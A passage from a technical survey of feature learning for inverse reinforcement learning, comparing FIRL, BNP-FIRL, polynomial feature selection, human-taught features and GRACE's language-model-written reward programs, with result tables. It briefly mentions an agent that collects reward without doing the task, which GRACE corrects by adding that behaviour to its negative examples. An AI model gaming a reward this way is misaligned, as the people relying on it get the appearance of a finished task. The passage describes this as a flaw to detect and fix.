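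Someone also had to decide where one category ends and the next begins. BNP-FIRL can merge categories, because "not below 20 mph and not above 40 mph" covers everything in between, but it can't divide them. If one category includes both three-lane and six-lane roads, no formula can separate them. In objectworld, Choi and Kim avoided this problem by supplying every whole-number distance up to the width of the grid. On the simulated highway, the thresholds stopped at 5, so BNP-FIRL could not have represented a driver who slows down 8 units away from a police car.

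Expressing rewards with conjunctions is a further restriction, because yes-or-no properties joined by "and" produce rewards that change in jumps. A penalty that grows steadily, such as a fixed amount per metre of road, would need many length categories, each with its own weight.

Choi and Kim also assumed that the features and weights are the same for every destination, so their model can't represent a driver who likes highways only on the way to the airport. Their method requires the designer to set α, β, the distribution of the weights and the confidence parameter η. FIRL has no prior to set, but it needs a margin and, if the expert makes mistakes, a penalty for violating the constraints.

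### When a needed property is missing

Choi and Kim call it "a small assumption" that the list of relevant properties is complete. In the three-room example, the expert goes to the centre only in room 1. If the list omits b, the property that picks out room 1, the learner cannot distinguish the three centres from one another, or the twelve arms from one another.

FIRL's quadratic program still finds a separate reward for each cell, but the tree can only split on a. The squared error is 2.13 after that split and stays there in every later round. The agent therefore never learns to enter the good centre, though the designer can at least tell from the remaining error that something is wrong.

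BNP-FIRL would reach the same behaviour with less of a warning. The expert goes to the centre in 4 of the 12 demonstrations and stays put in the other 8. Suppose ηγ = 1, we count only the first decision in each demonstration, and going and staying are the only options. The likelihood is then highest when the weight on a is ln(4/8), or about −0.7. This weight describes an expert who slightly dislikes centres and makes a mistake a third of the time, although the real expert made no mistakes.

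A missing property can also distort the weights of properties that are on the list. Suppose taxi drivers dislike steep roads, with a penalty of 2 per steep segment, and 80% of living streets are steep but only 10% of other roads are. A learner that knows the road type but not the slope would assign average penalties of roughly 1.6 to living streets and 0.2 to other roads. In a flat city, it would still steer drivers away from living streets for no reason.

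### Is this feature selection or feature learning?

Hahn and Zoubir regard BNP-FIRL as selecting features more than learning them, and propose a method that infers features from the data. It models each observed state as a weighted sum of hidden features plus noise, and uses an Indian buffet process (IBP) to infer how many features there are. Each feature favours a particular action, and the agent's choice depends on the mix of features in the current state.

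However, their method learns a policy rather than a reward and leaves out the transition model, so it gives up much of IRL's advantage in transfer.

The taxi results partly support their description of BNP-FIRL, since most of the formulas it learned there were single properties from the list. But it also built new combinations, such as a∧¬b in objectworld. So BNP-FIRL seems to both select properties from the list and learn combinations of them.

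In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that for most real-world tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance, and that even expert designers find it hard to choose good ones. They also criticize FIRL because it doesn't suit continuous states, starts from hand-engineered features, and needs a reward that can be expressed with conjunctions of those features.

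One reply is that listing properties that might matter is much easier than finding the right combinations. Even the 18 taxi properties form hundreds of millions of conjunctions, and a person designing reward features by hand would have to pick the useful ones. In the highway comparison by Levine and colleagues, FIRL also handled many irrelevant features better than linear MMP and MMPBoost did, so a designer who uses it can include properties that may not matter. However, a longer list makes it more likely that two properties are indistinguishable in the demonstrations.

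This reply works well when the properties are already in a database, as they were for the taxis. It works less well for a robot arm, where someone has to write a program to check whether a cup is upright or too close to a laptop. It also doesn't help with properties that nobody thought of.

### Polynomials of the raw state

For robots whose state is a short list of numbers, a program can generate the candidate features. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses each state variable and each product of two variables, including squares. With d variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, has four variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), so it has 14 candidates. An agent that matches the expert's averages for all 14 also matches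 the means, variances and covariances of the states the expert visits.

The method then chooses among the candidates in three steps:

1. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations.
2. Score each demonstration by adding up the logarithms of these estimates for the states it visits.
3. Keep the candidates whose totals over a demonstration correlate most strongly with its score.

The reasoning comes from MaxEnt, in which the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equals its total reward minus a constant. If more probable demonstrations have higher rewards, features that predict their probability should also help predict the reward. MaxEnt then sets the weights of the chosen features.

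How often an expert visits a state does not reliably show what the expert wants. For example, a pendulum that always starts hanging down spends time in that position in every demonstration, even though the goal is to swing it up.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks. They trained an agent on each learned reward, then measured the true reward it collected, where higher is better:

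| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The hand-picked features did well only on Pendulum, despite several attempts to improve them. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing above a certain height, the agent never succeeded with them. Selecting from the candidate features made a large difference only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using every candidate gave about the same reward as using the selected ones, though the selected features kept the agent's states closer to the expert's.

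The follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, adds products of three variables, which gives a simulated robot with 17 state variables 1,139 candidate features. "Unsupervised" means that the selection doesn't use the true reward, and the first study's selection didn't either. The follow-up scores demonstrations by how common each pair of consecutive states is, so the score also reflects how the robot moves. To reduce accidental correlations, it adds trajectories from a barely trained agent and labels them as improbable.

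The follow-up tested these features on four simulated walking robots. It compared them with hand-made features and with AIRL, an IRL method that represents the reward as a neural network and trains it to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's:

| Robot | State variables only | Manual features | AIRL | Selected features | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
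| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The selected features beat the alternatives on every robot. On Ant they also beat the expert, but the results varied so much between runs that this lead means little. A person can read and edit the learned rewards, which had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the neural network. For HalfCheetah, forward speed has a large positive weight. Doubling that weight raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09.

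These results come from simulated experts trained on the true reward, with 100 to 150 demonstrations per robot, so they don't show how the method handles human mistakes. The raw variables were also unusually convenient, because they included forward speed and the true reward was mostly about moving forward. A taxi's raw state might instead be its latitude and longitude. A cubic polynomial of those describes a smooth surface over San Francisco, which doesn't capture hard left turns and wouldn't transfer to another city.

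*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids choosing a family of candidates. A small change to an optimal policy's parameters can't increase its expected reward, so the gradient of that reward with respect to the parameters is zero. The method generates basis functions that span all the rewards for which the expert's policy has zero gradient. The features therefore come from the expert's policy, but a designer still has to choose how to parameterize that policy.

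### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and colleagues have people teach a robot the missing feature directly. A person guides the robot's arm through "feature traces", which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe. The person doesn't have to give numbers or write a program.

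A neural network then learns a function φ from the order of the states. For two states s and s′ in the same trace, it models the probability that the feature is stronger in s as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training pushes this probability towards 1 when s comes earlier in the trace. It also pushes the probability towards 0.5 for the starting points of any two traces, and for their end points, so that all traces share the same scale. Even a few traces provide a lot of data. Ten traces with 31 states each contain 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 45 pairs of starting points and 45 pairs of end points.

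The robot can also detect when it needs a new feature. If someone pushes the arm to correct it, the robot works out the most efficient push u* that would have changed its known features in the same way. Its confidence that those features explain the actual push u is proportional to

1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

If the person pushes with a strength of 5 and the most efficient push has a strength of 4.9, the difference of their squares is about 1. If the most efficient push has a strength of 3, the difference is 16 and the confidence is about 16 times lower. When the confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. A clumsy push can also lower the confidence, but the person can clear up the confusion when the robot asks, whereas BNP-FIRL would treat the three-room expert as careless.

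Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features and checked them on 10,000 states, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from a laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

They also ran a study in which 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to teach three features to a simulated arm. The resulting features were less accurate on average than the researchers' own, but much closer to them in accuracy than to random features. The difference between participants and researchers was not statistically significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

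In tests where the robot lacked one feature, teaching it that feature produced rewards that generalised better than those a deep network learned from demonstrations. This was true even though the network had more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration against 31 per trace used to teach the feature. The advantage was less clear when the robot started with no features and novices taught it all of them in simulation.

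Bobu and colleagues still had to do a little feature selection by hand. Their raw state consisted of 27 position coordinates for the robot's joints and the objects, plus the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on positions and orientations together worked poorly because of accidental correlations, so they gave the network only positions or only orientations, depending on which each feature needed.

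Feature traces also suit properties that fade gradually, but there are no natural steps between "one-way" and "not one-way." And because φ is a number, someone would have to choose thresholds before FIRL or BNP-FIRL could use it in a conjunction.

### Reward code written by a language model

A language model has been trained on a lot of text about cups, roads and computer programs, so it may be able to suggest properties that a designer would otherwise have to list. Earlier systems that used language models to write reward functions relied on a description of the task or on the true reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations instead and produces the reward as a Python program, which can contain conditions, counts and distances as well as conjunctions.

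It starts by showing a language model some expert and random trajectories and asking for a set of reward programs. An evolutionary search then improves them. A program scores well if it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others:

fitness = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

Here r(s) is the program's reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In each generation, the search picks programs, favoring those with high fitness. It gives the language model each program's code and states that the program scored badly, and the model writes a revised version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats this for up to 100 generations, with a population of 20.

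GRACE can also train an agent on the best reward so far and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples. If the agent has found a way to collect reward without doing the task, the next round can correct the reward program.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per level, the learned programs gave every expert state in the test data a higher reward than the negative ones. They then trained agents on these rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an imitation method that used 2,000 demonstrations per level. The share of successful attempts on some of the levels was:

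| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

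GRACE sometimes did better than the true reward, probably because the true reward arrives only on success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress.

Sapora and colleagues invented the three levels marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. On two of these, agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward, so the results are of little use for judging GRACE. On the third, agents succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true reward. GRACE may depend on the language model having seen similar tasks, but one level isn't enough to show this.

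The perfect scores on test data are also less impressive than they look, because an expert's final state can be easy to tell from a random one. For the level with two balls, GRACE sometimes produced a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. For the level with two doors, its reward often left out the order in which the agent should open them. Only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a positive example, and that state may not show which door opened first. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, though someone or something has to produce it.

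GRACE also learned rewards for four simulated robots. Using the openly available model Qwen3-Coder-30B, it outscored GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations each on Hopper, Walker and Ant, but both outscored it on Humanoid, which has many more state variables. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly. GRACE called the model about 2,000 times for each robot.

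### Whether a language model replaces the designer

Sapora and colleagues attribute GRACE's success with few demonstrations to the language model's prior knowledge. That knowledge replaces much of the designer's work when the state contains recognisable words or objects. In BabyAI, GRACE generated its own functions for finding the agent, recognising the target and measuring the distance between them.

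In the robot tasks, the generated code refers to state variables by number, so the model's general knowledge probably helped less. The model wrote code to compare each variable's average and spread between expert and other trajectories, which is closer to the statistical selection of polynomial features.

The knowledge also brings assumptions that nobody chose. GRACE's first program for one BabyAI task used a wrong colour code, which the search corrected using the demonstrations. Other assumptions may survive because no demonstration contradicts them. GRACE's reward for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 for a complete match. It counts the task as done even if the timer hasn't started, and it defaults to 60 seconds if the requested time can't be determined. That default is unlikely to have come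 from a few successful demonstrations.

A person can find such choices by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the timer program is more than 200 lines long, whereas the nine taxi formulas fit in a small table. A designer can also calculate how strongly BNP-FIRL's prior favours one formula over another before using any demonstrations. GRACE has no comparable calculation, and its fitness score does not penalise long programs.

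Code is also poorly suited to raw images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to go to a cat, which is hard to recognise with code. They suggest letting the language model call existing image-recognition tools, or leaving gaps in the program for small neural networks to fill. This would leave less code to write, but any errors in those tools would become part of the reward.

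A more cautious option is to use a language model only to suggest atomic features, and leave the combinations and weights to BNP-FIRL. For the taxi data, a model could easily suggest steep hills and traffic lights. If the routes gave no evidence that drivers cared about these features, the sampler would tend to switch them off. Someone would still have to find a map that records the hills and lights.
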